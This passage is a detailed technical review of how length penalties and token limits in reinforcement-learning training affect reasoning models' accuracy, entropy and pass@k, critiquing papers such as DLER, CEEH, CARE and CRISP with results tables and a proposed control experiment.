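| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.1% (21k) | 30.6% (35k) | 37.7% (15k) |

Speciale beats V3.2 on every test and writes more each time, from 39% more on the November HMMT to more than twice as much on GPQA Diamond. On the February HMMT, it makes about a tenth as many errors as V3.2. DeepSeek attributes the difference to length. It set stricter token limits on V3.2 to reduce cost and delay, and says these limits constrained V3.2's scores.

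However, the two versions differ in more than the penalty. V3.2 learned reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning, while Speciale trained only on reasoning data. Speciale also had an extra dataset and reward for mathematical proofs. The proof material probably can't explain the whole gap, because Speciale also did better than V3.2 on programming. Training only on reasoning data might explain much more of it. DeepSeek doesn't report a model that differs from V3.2 only in the length penalty, so nobody can say how much of the gap the penalty caused.

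Gemini 3.0 Pro scores higher than V3.2 on all eight tests and uses fewer tokens on seven of them. Different companies' token counts aren't exactly comparable, but some of these gaps are large. So the hard problems don't need 27,000 or 45,000 tokens from every model. If V3.2's responses are too short, that may be because V3.2 needs more attempts to find a solution that a better model finds sooner.

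V3.2 also writes too much in some settings, despite its length penalty. In tests of software tool use, it often needlessly rechecked its work until it exceeded its 128,000-token limit, which DeepSeek says lowered its scores. The problem was worst on tasks involving GitHub and a web browser. These tools weren't part of its reinforcement learning, so any brevity it learned from the penalty may not have carried over to them.

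DeepSeek favored long reasoning traces when choosing programs to submit for the hard problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. Speciale generated 500 programs per problem. DeepSeek removed those that failed the sample tests, ran too long or came with a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, then submitted the 50 with the longest traces. Hassid and colleagues had success with the opposite rule, keeping the shortest traces. Speciale reached the gold-medal standard, but DeepSeek doesn't compare this selection method with any other.

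### Which problems are sensitive to length?

An average over a whole test can't show which problems depend on long reasoning. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses to each question in GSM8K and MATH500 from three models, Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B. They then grouped the questions by solve rate and measured how far each response's length was from the average length of the correct responses to the same question.

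Response length made little difference to accuracy on questions with a solve rate above 75% or at most 25%. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest when responses were about as long as the average correct response or slightly shorter, and it fell when they were much shorter or much longer.

This middle group contains only 20 to 36 of the 500 MATH500 problems, depending on the model, based on the counts that He and colleagues give for the other two groups. If shortening lowered accuracy on those problems by 20 points, the MATH500 score would fall by 0.8 to 1.4 points. This may be one reason why the tight token limit in Wu and colleagues' experiments lowered accuracy by 8 or 9 points on AIME 2024 but by less than one point on MATH500.

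The hardest questions appear insensitive to shortening partly because a low solve rate has little room to fall. If shortening cut a problem's solve rate from 10% to 5%, the change would hardly be visible on a graph of accuracy, but the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts would drop from 81% to 56%. Measuring accuracy in percentage points also exaggerates the importance of the middle group. Doubling the odds of success on every problem would raise a solve rate of 50% to 67%, but one of 5% only to 9.5%.

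The accuracy peak near the average correct length also doesn't by itself show that length affects accuracy. He and colleagues centered the length scale on the correct responses, so correct responses will tend to cluster near its center. If wrong responses vary more in length, accuracy will fall on both sides of the center even if length has no effect.

They therefore also changed the length by training. For one set of models, the reward was

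reward = correct − L/6,144

where L is the length of the response and 6,144 is the maximum length in training. On problems that the original model solved between 25% and 50% of the time, responses became shorter and accuracy often rose. On the easiest problems accuracy fell slightly, and on the hardest it hardly changed. He and colleagues suggest that on partly solvable problems, the model often finds the right approach and then reasons its way out of it.

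That may be true, but the reward also included correctness. Reinforcement learning for correctness alone tends to raise accuracy on problems that a model solves some of the time, and this comparison by difficulty has no control trained that way. Reversing the sign of the length term for another set of models produced gains on some problems and losses on others. But this reward pushed responses towards the maximum length, and only 35% to 40% of responses from the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models still contained a final answer. Many of the losses could be due to responses running out of space.

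Rewarding brevity for too long can harm smaller models, even when the same penalty does little harm to a larger model in the same family. In Qwen3-1.7B, response length collapsed after about 35 steps and accuracy fell. In Qwen3-4B, correct responses kept getting shorter, but wrong ones stayed long and pushed the average length back up, while more and more responses ended without a usable answer. Qwen3-8B remained fairly stable.

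CARE, a method proposed by He and colleagues, rewards shorter or longer answers depending on the problem. It sorts a problem's 16 rollouts by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. If the shorter ones did better, the reward subtracts a length term, L/6,144. If the longer ones did better, it adds that term, and if they tied, only correctness counts. Compared with GRPO on correctness alone, CARE raised average accuracy over four mathematics tests by 2.6 points on the two smaller models and 1.0 on the largest, and used 8% to 11% fewer tokens.

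Two things make these gains hard to interpret:

- The signal is noisy. If eight of the 16 rollouts are correct and length is irrelevant, the two halves will still differ 62% of the time by chance.
- The tests stopped every response at 16,384 tokens, which favors shorter responses. The original Qwen3-4B averaged about 13,000 tokens on AIME 2025, so it must have hit that limit often.

Other methods have also shortened responses to harder problems without an obvious loss. *ExpThink* (2026) shortened responses to the hardest of MATH-500's five levels by about 4,740 tokens on average and raised accuracy on the second-hardest level by 6.3 points. The paper attributes this to its reward, which puts more weight on correctness when few rollouts succeed. *ConPress* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to write less. Both models' responses shrank least on the hardest levels,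 and accuracy stayed about the same.

These results show that a model can shorten its reasoning without losing accuracy, even on some problems that people find hard. They are weaker evidence about problems the model can barely solve, because capable models solve most MATH-500 problems nearly every time.

### Habits learned on easy problems

A penalty can do harm even if the training data contains no hard problems. Peng and colleagues had found that brevity learned on competition problems spread to easy ones. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* tested the reverse by training two models on 3,200 grade-school problems from GSM8K and then giving them MATH500 and AIME 2024. The reward for a correct answer of L tokens was

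1 + α/√L

and a wrong answer earned 0. With α = 10, a correct answer of 100 tokens earns 2 and one of 400 tokens earns 1.5. Between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens the reward changes by less than 0.01. Any response longer than 2,000 tokens lost its answer and counted as wrong.

The researchers repeated the training with different values of α. The table shows some of the results, with tokens per response in brackets.

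| Model | α | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Original | 76.5% (720) | 82.9% (5,446) | 27.7% (15,643) |
| | 2 | 86.2% (593) | 85.1% (3,606) | 33.3% (13,986) |
| | 5 | 86.3% (411) | 81.9% (3,350) | 33.7% (13,327) |
| | 20 | 81.6% (246) | 77.5% (2,620) | 28.3% (12,192) |
| | 30 | 79.8% (205) | 74.6% (2,569) | 21.7% (12,391) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Original | 92.6% (1,629) | 92.4% (4,141) | 54.7% (12,816) |
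| | 4 | 90.1% (218) | 91.3% (1,906) | 55.7% (9,058) |
| | 8 | 91.9% (139) | 88.5% (1,362) | 50.7% (9,618) |
| | 10 | 87.6% (133) | 78.9% (816) | 42.3% (7,242) |

A mild penalty did little harm to accuracy. With α = 2, the smaller model improved on all three tests, though some of that gain may come from the reinforcement learning rather than the penalty, since there is no run with α = 0. With α = 4, the larger model used 29% fewer tokens on AIME without losing accuracy.

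Strong penalties reduce accuracy on harder tests first. With α = 30, the smaller model scored 3.3 points above its original on GSM8K, but 8.3 points below it on MATH500 and 6.0 below it on AIME. With α = 8, the larger model stayed within a point of its original on GSM8K but lost about 4 points on both MATH500 and AIME. A developer who tested these models only on the kind of problem they were trained on would have missed these losses.

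The paper's summary makes the smaller model look slightly better than it was in any single run, because it combines the GSM8K and AIME scores for α = 5 with the MATH500 score for α = 2. With α = 5, the model's MATH500 score was one point below the original model's.

The reductions in length were smaller on harder problems. With α = 10, the larger model used 92% fewer tokens on GSM8K, 80% fewer on MATH500 and 43% fewer on AIME. The original model wrote a separate thinking section before every answer. After training, a model did so on only 26 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems and 162 of the 500 MATH500 problems, but still on all 30 AIME problems. The researchers take this as a sign that it can identify problems simple enough to answer directly. But it skipped the thinking section on two thirds of the MATH500 problems, and some of those may well have needed it.

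This is the best-controlled evidence in this area, because the runs for each model differ only in α. It shows that a stronger penalty on easy problems can lower accuracy on hard ones. The smaller model's loss on AIME could be partly chance, since there are only 30 problems with ten attempts at each, but the losses on MATH500 are too large to be explained by chance.

Between α = 20 and α = 30, the smaller model's AIME responses stayed about the same length, but its accuracy fell from 28.3% to 21.7%. If that drop is real, the strong penalty made the reasoning worse as well as shorter, so length alone doesn't explain all the lost accuracy.

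The researchers also trained the larger model on the same problems with Arora and Zanette's reward, and it scored 48.7% on AIME with responses of 9,721 tokens. Their own method scored higher with fewer tokens, which they attribute partly to its very light penalty on long answers. That can't be the direct reason, since answers in training were capped at 2,000 tokens. Their other explanation is more plausible. Their reward adds a bonus to 1 instead of subtracting a penalty from it, so even a long correct answer earns much more than a wrong one.

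*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that models trained to write less in one domain, such as mathematics, also write less on other tasks. It recommends penalising length only on problems the model has already mastered, and says that hard truncation methods "fail catastrophically". Hou and colleagues show that truncation can work when developers choose the limit carefully, so whether it fails probably depends on how tight the limit is.

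### Traces with nothing to spare

Most of the models above began with traces thousands of tokens long. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, applied a length penalty to a model that was already brief. They took Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned it on short worked solutions to grade-school problems, and then trained it with GRPO and the reward

reward = correct − 0.005 × L

| Test | Before | After 30 steps | After 50 steps |
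|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% (78 tokens) | 41.6% (48) | 35.6% (29) |
| GSM-Hard (the same kind of problem with larger numbers) | 15.3% (97) | 12.2% (60) | 8.1% (40) |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 64.3% (40) | 60.7% (26) | 54.3% (17) |
| MultiArith (simpler word problems) | 97.8% (41) | 92.2% (28) | 83.9% (18) |

Accuracy fell on every test. GSM-Hard, the hardest, had the smallest drop in points but the largest in proportion. It lost nearly half of its correct answers, compared with a third on GSM8K and about a seventh on the two simpler tests. This is the scale effect again, and it would make GSM-Hard's curve look the flattest.

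Xie and colleagues conclude that penalising the length of written reasoning isn't enough. But their penalty was so large that saving two tokens raised the reward as much as gaining a percentage point of accuracy. On GSM8K, the model's average reward (accuracy minus the length penalty) would have been 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 before training and 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209 afterwards. The average reward rose even though accuracy fell by 18 points, so the model was learning what it was rewarded for. They also report no control trained without the penalty.

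A little algebra shows why such a reward is hardest on difficult problems. *PACE* (2026), which is unrelated to Lee and Yu's method of the same name, considers the reward that Peng and colleagues analysed, 1 − γL for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer is then better than giving up immediately only if

L < 1/γ

With γ = 0.005 the limit is 200 tokens, and nearly all of this model's solutions would be shorter. But here wrong answers pay for their length as well. If the model succeeds with probability p after writing L tokens, its expected reward is p − γL, and writing is better than giving up only if

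L < p/γ

On GSM-Hard, p is 0.153, so the limit falls to 31 tokens, while the solutions averaged 97. This kind of reward puts hard problems at a disadvantage both because they need more tokens and because each attempt is less likely to succeed.

The large length penalty explains why the model kept shortening its solutions, but not why accuracy fell so much with each cut. On the same test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could use 87% fewer tokens and lose only 2.5 points. The obvious difference is how much unnecessary text there was to remove. A 78-token solution has little room for repeated checking, and most of it is probably the calculation itself. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that cutting into the calculation would reduce accuracy. On problems that it calls irreducible, leaving out intermediate steps removes results that the model needs to continue.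 Its analysis concerns models that reason without writing the steps down, but a written solution with missing steps raises a similar difficulty.

Xie and colleagues trained a compressor that replaces a few words with a single internal vector, and tested it on Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on GSM-Hard fell from 54.7% to 17.3% when the compressor replaced randomly chosen stretches of text, but only to 51.8% when it kept the numbers and replaced text between them. This fits the idea that intermediate results are the part of the reasoning a model can't do without. However, random replacement kept only about 30% of the original length, while keeping the numbers left about 80%, so the amount of compression may explain much of the difference.

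### Was the lost text search?

Reduced exploration probably doesn't explain the 1-billion-parameter model's loss of accuracy, because a 78-token trace hardly has room to try one approach, abandon it and start another. Shortening can also lower accuracy by removing steps that a single approach needs. The two causes would look the same in a table of scores.

For the longer traces, we can only infer that the model searched less. The experiment with α shows that a strong penalty on easy problems caused the losses on hard ones, but it doesn't show how the model's reasoning changed. The model may have tried fewer approaches, checked less, or skipped steps within each approach. In the ablation of SWAP, a penalty on the whole response lowered accuracy on MATH-500 but raised it on AIME 2024, which doesn't show how the reasoning changed either. *ExpThink* comes closest to examining the traces themselves.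 It counts words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and finds that the number of steps fell by 63%, but those words can mark real search as easily as hesitation.

None of these comparisons reports pass@k, either. If Speciale solves the same problems as V3.2 but more reliably, the stricter length limits made V3.2 less consistent. But if it solves problems that V3.2 never gets right in a hundred attempts, V3.2 may have lost some of its ability to find solutions. Even that wouldn't show that the length penalty was to blame, because entropy collapse can happen without one.

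## Is the loss due to the penalty or to the way the model is trained?

When a length penalty lowers accuracy, the training algorithm may be partly responsible. It determines how much each rollout counts and how far one update can move the model, so a different algorithm might lose less accuracy under the same penalty. Luo and colleagues attribute the loss to the penalty, arguing that rewarding brevity makes policy entropy collapse, after which the model stops discovering solutions to hard problems. Liu and colleagues, who developed DLER at NVIDIA, argue that the algorithm is responsible, because even plain truncation does not lower accuracy once developers correct the optimisation.

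### The case against the penalty

Rewarding the shortest correct rollouts moves probability towards a few short routes, which lowers policy entropy. This does little harm on easy problems, where the short routes work, but on hard problems similar rollouts are likely to fail together.

Luo and colleagues' remedy, called CEEH, compresses responses to easy problems and encourages exploration on hard ones. To tell them apart, it keeps a running estimate of the model's solve rate on each problem. After each group of 12 rollouts,

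new estimate = old estimate + η × (current solve rate − old estimate)

where η is 0.2 if the current solve rate is above the old estimate and 0.05 otherwise. CEEH treats a problem as hard if its estimate is below the average for the whole training set. The slow downward rate stops one unlucky group from changing a problem's label, but it also makes CEEH slow to notice a real loss. If the estimate stood at 90% and the model then stopped solving the problem altogether, it would take 12 more visits to that problem for the estimate to fall below 50%.

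CEEH has two ways of encouraging exploration. One adds the policy's entropy to the training objective, with five times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones. The weight at training step t of T follows λ₀cos(πt/T). As printed, this formula makes the weight negative in the second half of training, which would push entropy down, most strongly on hard problems. Such schedules usually stop at zero, so the formula may be a misprint.

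The other version raises the advantage of uncertain tokens, on hard problems only, by

min(αH, |A|/κ)

where H is the entropy, A is the rollout's advantage, and α and κ are constants, with κ above 1. The cap of |A|/κ prevents the bonus from making a negative advantage positive. But when all 12 rollouts fail, A is 0 and so is the bonus. This version therefore gives no direct encouragement to explore on problems where the model hasn't found anything yet.

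The length penalty compares each correct response with the shortest correct response to that problem so far, L_min:

reward = 1 − β(L − L_min)/L_min

With β = 0.1, a correct answer twice as long as the record earns 0.9. The penalty applies only when the current solve rate is above the running estimate, and a cap keeps the reward for a correct answer above that for a wrong one. Because L_min can only fall, a single lucky short success permanently lowers the length against which later answers are measured. In the earlier three-approach example, L_min would soon be 2,000 tokens, and a successful search of 6,000 tokens would earn 0.8 whenever the penalty applied.

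### What do CEEH's results show?

Luo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 5,000 mathematics problems, once with each version of CEEH and once with Arora and Zanette's length penalty alone. Their pass@16 scores don't support their conclusion that the length penalty alone "consistently degrades" pass@k.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
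| None (original model) | 97.8% | 97.2% | 97.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| Plain length penalty | 97.6% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 81.8% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| CEEH, entropy in the objective | 98.3% | 97.2% | 97.5% | 82.2% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| CEEH, entropy in the advantage | 98.1% | 97.2% | 97.5% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 63.3% |

With the plain penalty, the score is unchanged on three of the six tests. It falls by one problem out of 30 on AIME 2024, one out of 500 on MATH500, and about three out of 1,319 on GSM8K. The largest change in the table is CEEH's gain of two problems on AIME 2025, and any of these differences could be due to chance.

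The plain penalty also caused little loss of accuracy for entropy collapse to explain. It shortened AIME 2024 responses by only 8%, and pass@1 went from 50.6% to 50.2%. CEEH with entropy in the objective did better on both measures, shortening responses by 34% and scoring 53.8%, but the test cut responses off at 16,000 tokens, which favors the model with the shorter responses.

The entropy curves are better evidence. In both versions of CEEH, training with a larger β gave lower policy entropy, so a stronger length penalty seems to reduce entropy. It's less clear that this matters for accuracy. Doubling β lowered AIME 2024 accuracy by 2.1 points in one version and 2.9 in the other, and each drop is worth less than one problem. AIME 2025 accuracy changed by only 0.2 points in either direction.

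Another experiment varied the extra weight given to entropy on hard problems, apparently in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, since it repeats that model's main results. Raising this weight from two to ten times the weight for easy problems increased accuracy on all six tests, by an average of one point. This would be expected if entropy helps, but responses also got longer on five of the six tests, so the extra length may have caused the improvement.

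CEEH's lead over the plain penalty does not isolate the effect of entropy either, because the two methods use different length penalties. CEEH also raises the limit on how much an update can increase a token's probability, one of the optimisation changes that Liu and colleagues recommend.

### The case against the optimiser

Liu and colleagues used a truncation penalty with a 4,000-token limit and asked why training a model this way with ordinary GRPO lowers its accuracy. They found three problems in the training and proposed a fix for each.

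The first is noisy advantages. On 512 problems with 16 rollouts each, they measured the variance of the advantages before training as 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.4 with a limit of 4,000. They argue that higher variance makes GRPO's advantages more biased, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a small group.

Neither the measurement nor the proof is convincing. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the advantages have a variance of 1 in any group with mixed results and 0 in any other group. If 0.29 and 0.4 are variances of those advantages, they are just the shares of problems with mixed results. The proof assumes that the average of 1 divided by the standard deviation grows with the underlying spread of rewards, but that average shrinks as the spread grows.

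The remedy has better support. Liu and colleagues still subtract each group's mean reward, but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. Under GRPO, the advantage of a lone success among 16 rollouts is 3.9 times that of each success in an evenly divided group. With a shared divisor, it is only 1.9 times as large. When rollouts are truncated, a lone success depends partly on which rollout happened to finish in time, so it makes sense to give it less weight. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling during training with GRPO, but began to recover after about 100 steps with batch-wise normalisation. Accuracy was about 3 points higher with batch-wise normalisation, at roughly the same length.

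The second fault is in clipping, which stops GRPO from reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction, usually 20%, since the rollouts were sampled. This hardly restricts a likely word, which can go from 80% to 96%, but a word at 1% can go only to 1.2%. Only about 1% of tokens reached the upper or lower limit, but many of these were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which often begin a check or a new approach. Clipping kept training from making these words much more likely when they appeared in successful rollouts.

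Liu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one at 20%. Entropy then dropped at first but later rose, whereas without this change it collapsed. Both runs had the same length penalty, so the penalty alone doesn't determine whether entropy collapses.

The third fault is lack of feedback. At the start of training, all 16 rollouts received no reward on nearly half the problems, mostly because they ran past the limit. Later, all 16 were correct on nearly 40% of problems. Like DAPO, DLER discards both kinds of group and samples new problems until the batch is full. Without this step, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens even though the limit was 4,000. With it, they shortened quickly at first and then grew again to use the available tokens.

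This remedy requires extra computation. If half the groups are uniform, filling a batch of 512 takes about 1,024 problems, so each step needs twice as many rollouts. It also can't help with a problem whose correct solutions all run past 4,000 tokens. That problem stays out of training unless the model happens to find a shorter solution.

### What did DLER recover?

With all three remedies, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to five sets of mathematics problems were 69% shorter on average, and its accuracy was slightly higher than the original model's on every set. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses were 77% shorter, and its accuracy rose by 2.6 to 8.5 points.

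Liu and colleagues then trained the larger model with the same recipe and several other length penalties, including L1-Max. No penalty was clearly better than truncation. The penalties differed mainly in how much accuracy the model lost in exchange for shorter responses. When the recipe used an existing reward called Laser, it produced a more accurate model than the released Laser models, with similar or shorter responses. This supports the view that the loss is due to the optimiser, because the reward was much the same and the training differed. However, Liu and colleagues didn't train the released models, so other settings may have differed too.

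The original model didn't have DLER's 450 steps of extra training, so the recovered accuracy doesn't show that truncation was harmless. The comparisons between GRPO and the improved recipe are fairer, but every run in them had a length limit. They show that one way of training under a limit is better than another, but not how much accuracy is lost to the limit under the better one.

An experiment with a stronger starting model provides some evidence. Liu and colleagues applied the clipping change and a 6,000-token limit to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which NVIDIA had already trained heavily for reasoning. Its average response fell from 5,996 tokens to 2,735, and its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the public training problems, which were too few and too easy for such a capable model. But accuracy would also have fallen if the limit reduced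 it and further training could add too little to make up the difference. The loss is less than one problem, so it may have neither cause.

They repaired it by merging the two models. They took the largest 25% of the parameter changes, multiplied them by 0.7 and added them to the original model. This brought AIME 2024 accuracy back to 66.7% but lengthened the responses on that test from 3,867 tokens to 5,013. The merged model may have recovered because it was closer to the original or because it wrote more.

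A difficulty-aware variant, DA-DLER, trains the DLER models for another 150 steps. It lowers the limit to 2,000 tokens on problems that the model solves at least half the time and keeps it at 4,000 on the rest. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses became 10% shorter on average. Its accuracy hardly changed on four of the five sets, but on AIME 2024, the hardest set, it fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

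### High entropy, fewer solutions

DLER doesn't seem to suffer from entropy collapse. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter DLER model produced slightly more high-entropy tokens than the original, whereas a released Laser model produced far fewer. Yet the DLER model's pass@16 was eight points below the original's. The same pattern appears more gradually in the smaller model.

| Attempts per problem (AIME 2024) | Original 1.5-billion-parameter model | After DLER |
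|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.8% | 34.4% |
| 4 | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 16 | 71.6% | 67.1% |
| 32 | 78.7% | 70.2% |
| 64 | 80.0% | 76.7% |

Reinforcement learning without a length penalty often has this effect too, so the table doesn't show that truncation caused the fall. It does show that keeping entropy up isn't enough to stop pass@k from falling, as Yue and colleagues' temperature experiment also suggested.

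One reason may be that researchers usually measure entropy per token. The larger DLER model's AIME responses are about a quarter as long as the original model's, so at the same entropy per token, each contains about a quarter as many uncertain choices. Liu and colleagues' word counts fit this. Words that signal hesitation, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", fell from 207 per response to 51, but barely changed per step, from 0.45 to 0.43.

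Liu and colleagues emphasise speed, reporting that parallel responses from the DLER-trained model raise AIME 2024 accuracy by 28 points with less waiting time. But they compare 256 responses from that model with a single response from the original. The 256 responses together use about 60 times as many tokens as the single one, so the result isn't evidence that the model explores as well as it did before training with DLER.

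### Shortening first, exploring later

If brevity and exploration interfere with each other, developers could train for them at different times. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression*. They describe an "entropy conflict", in which rewarding brevity lowers entropy and rewarding correctness raises it. Both rewards affect words such as "Therefore" and "Alternatively", because these words receive unusually large updates in successful rollouts but also make responses longer.

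They derive the conflict from the fact that extra information can't, on average, increase uncertainty about a variable. That fact doesn't determine how entropy changes when training changes the model, and DLER's entropy rose under a length penalty. Rewarding correctness doesn't always raise entropy either. Luo and colleagues cite several studies in which entropy collapsed under such rewards.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments are more useful than this derivation. In their compression stage, responses over 4,096 tokens get no reward, and the model learns only from correct responses, with more weight on the shorter ones. The exploration stage uses ordinary GRPO but samples more randomly and applies only a mild penalty to very long responses. Each stage lasts 400 steps. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with tokens per response in brackets.

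| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.3% (16,927) | 87.2% (5,485) | 84.6% (1,909) |
| Exploration only | 40.0% (15,127) | 88.6% (5,135) | 87.9% (2,202) |
| Exploration, then compression | 30.0% (3,763) | 83.6% (1,089) | 80.9% (460) |
| Compression, then exploration | 36.7% (3,634) | 87.4% (1,180) | 87.2% (586) |
| Compression, then exploration, 2,048-token limit | 33.3% (3,418) | 84.6% (1,017) | 85.1% (412) |
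| Compression, then exploration, 8,192-token limit | 43.3% (6,662) | 87.6% (1,690) | 87.3% (700) |

Compressing first gives 6.3 points more on GSM8K than compressing last, with responses of broadly similar length. That difference is too large to be chance on 1,319 problems. So the accuracy of a shortened model depends on how developers shorten its responses as well as on how short they become. Entropy may not explain the difference, though, because a model that compresses last gets no chance to relearn how to solve problems in the shorter style.

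The token limit also affects accuracy. With the stages in the better order, lowering the limit from 8,192 tokens to 2,048 reduced accuracy by 3.0 points on MATH, 2.2 on GSM8K and 10 on AIME 2024. The AIME scores seem to come from one attempt per problem, so a 10-point drop is a difference of three problems, but accuracy fell on the other two tests as well.

The exploration-only model is close to the control that DLER lacks, since it was trained with reinforcement learning but without the compression stage. It scored higher than the compressed model on all three tests, even though it had half as many training steps. The differences are small (one problem on AIME 2024, 1.2 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K), but they suggest that compression lowered the scores.

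The 7-billion-parameter model did less well. Its responses were about 70% to 80% shorter, but it scored lower than the original model on four of six tests, including drops of 3.4 points on AIME 2024 and 2.7 on OlympiadBench.

Zhu and colleagues also tried pursuing both aims at once, rewarding brevity on problems the model solved at least half the time and correctness on the rest, much as CEEH does. The responses stopped getting shorter after about 400 training steps and hardly changed over the next 400. Zhu and colleagues take this as proof that the two aims conflict, but the responses may also have stopped getting shorter because the model had reached a reasonable balance between the two rewards.

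### Shortening without a reward

*CRISP* (2026) avoids the problem of the missing control, because it shortens responses without training for correctness. It uses two copies of one model. The teacher gets an instruction to be concise along with the problem, and the student gets only the problem. The student writes a response, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

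Σ p_student × log(p_student / p_teacher)

at each position, where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. If the student gives "Alternatively" a probability of 10% and the concise teacher gives it 1%, training makes the student less likely to write it. Every 50 steps, the teacher becomes a copy of the current student, which shifts the target towards still shorter responses.

*CRISP* reports that this method doesn't reduce entropy. (It lists DLER among the methods that do, which contradicts DLER's own measurements.) If entropy collapse were the main reason that shortening hurts, the method should preserve accuracy on hard problems. Qwen3-8B wrote 57% less on MATH-500 with no loss of accuracy, but it did much worse on AIME 2025, which is harder.

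| Version (AIME 2025, tokens in brackets) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.4% (16,492) | 69.2% (15,622) |
| Asked to be concise, no training | 62.1% (14,194) | 66.2% (12,478) |
| Trained to be concise | 58.8% (11,804) | 62.9% (10,611) |
| Asked to be concise but careful on hard problems, no training | 63.7% (15,622) | 71.7% (14,038) |
| Trained to be concise but careful on hard problems | 65.8% (13,605) | 67.1% (12,990) |

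Training Qwen3-8B to be concise lowered its score by 11.6 points. Most of that loss, 8.3 points, appeared when the researchers only asked the original model to be concise. Its parameters hadn't changed, so neither a length penalty nor a faulty optimiser can have caused that drop. The model may need the text it leaves out. However, with 30 problems and eight attempts at each, the standard error of such a difference could be as large as 4.6 points, and the larger model's score rose with the more careful instruction. Brevity itself is still a third possible cause, and neither Luo and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues isolate it.

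CRISP also shows that changing the training procedure can greatly reduce accuracy even when the instruction to be concise stays the same. Updating the teacher after every step instead of every 50 reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 to 6.7%, compared with 75.0% under the usual schedule. Measuring the difference between student and teacher in the opposite direction, with the teacher's probabilities as weights, reduced accuracy to 0.4%, and every response ran to the 30,000-token limit.

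### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The two accounts reach different conclusions, but both treat entropy collapse as harmful. Their training methods also both avoid dividing by each group's standard deviation and let rare words gain probability faster. Both accounts could be right if a length penalty makes entropy collapse under ordinary GRPO and a better algorithm prevents it.

The evidence that training matters is fairly strong, since changing the order of two training stages changed accuracy by several points at similar lengths. There is also reason to think that a tight length limit causes some loss under any training recipe. The evidence that lower entropy leads to lost solutions is the weakest. CEEH's pass@16 scores hardly changed, and DLER's fell without a collapse.

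Testing this properly takes at least four otherwise identical training runs. Two would use ordinary GRPO and two would use DLER's recipe, and one of each pair would have no length limit. Suppose the accuracies came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Ordinary GRPO | DLER's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| No length limit | 60% | ? |
| 4,000-token limit | 52% | 56% |

Liu and colleagues ran the two experiments in the bottom row. Whether the optimiser caused most of the loss depends on the missing number, the recipe's score without the limit. If it is 57%, the recipe has reduced the loss from the limit from 8 points to 1, and the optimiser was the main cause. If it is 64%, the limit still lowers the score by 8 points, and the recipe is just a better way to train any model.

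Repeating all four runs with only the entropy term from CEEH added would test the role of entropy. If entropy collapse causes the loss, the term should help the length-limited models much more than the others. Applying the term to randomly chosen problems instead of hard ones would show whether the difficulty estimate matters. Asking the models trained without a length limit to be concise would show how much brevity alone reduces accuracy.

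The comparison needs pass@k as well as pass@1, and far more than 30 problems. An accuracy averaged over 16 attempts on AIME can have a standard error of 2.3 points. If all four accuracies do, the difference between the two drops in accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points, so an effect of 5 points could easily be noise. With 300 problems of similar difficulty, that standard error would be about 1.5 points.

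## What else changes when a model is trained to be brief?

Accuracy and pass@k measure whether a model trained to be brief can still reach the right answer, but not how it reaches it. The model may check its work less or choose a quicker method. Its trace may also no longer include something that influenced the answer, which matters to developers who read traces to find out why a model behaved as it did.

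### Fewer second thoughts

Arora and Zanette counted certain words in their 7-billion-parameter model's answers to MATH500 problems. They took words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of backtracking, and "alternatively" and "another way" as signs of exploration. With their strongest length penalty, α = 0.4, signs of backtracking fell from 19.14 per answer to 6.39.

The raw count of backtracks falls when answers get shorter, even if the model backtracks as readily as before. Here the count fell by two thirds, but the average answer also shrank, from 4,086 tokens to 1,678. Backtracking per 1,000 tokens fell by only about a fifth, from 4.7 to 3.8.

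| Training | Tokens per answer | Backtracking per answer | Backtracking per 1,000 tokens | Exploration per answer | Exploration per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4,086 | 19.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| α = 0.05 | 2,976 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| α = 0.1 | 2,568 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| α = 0.2 | 2,121 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| α = 0.4 | 1,678 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

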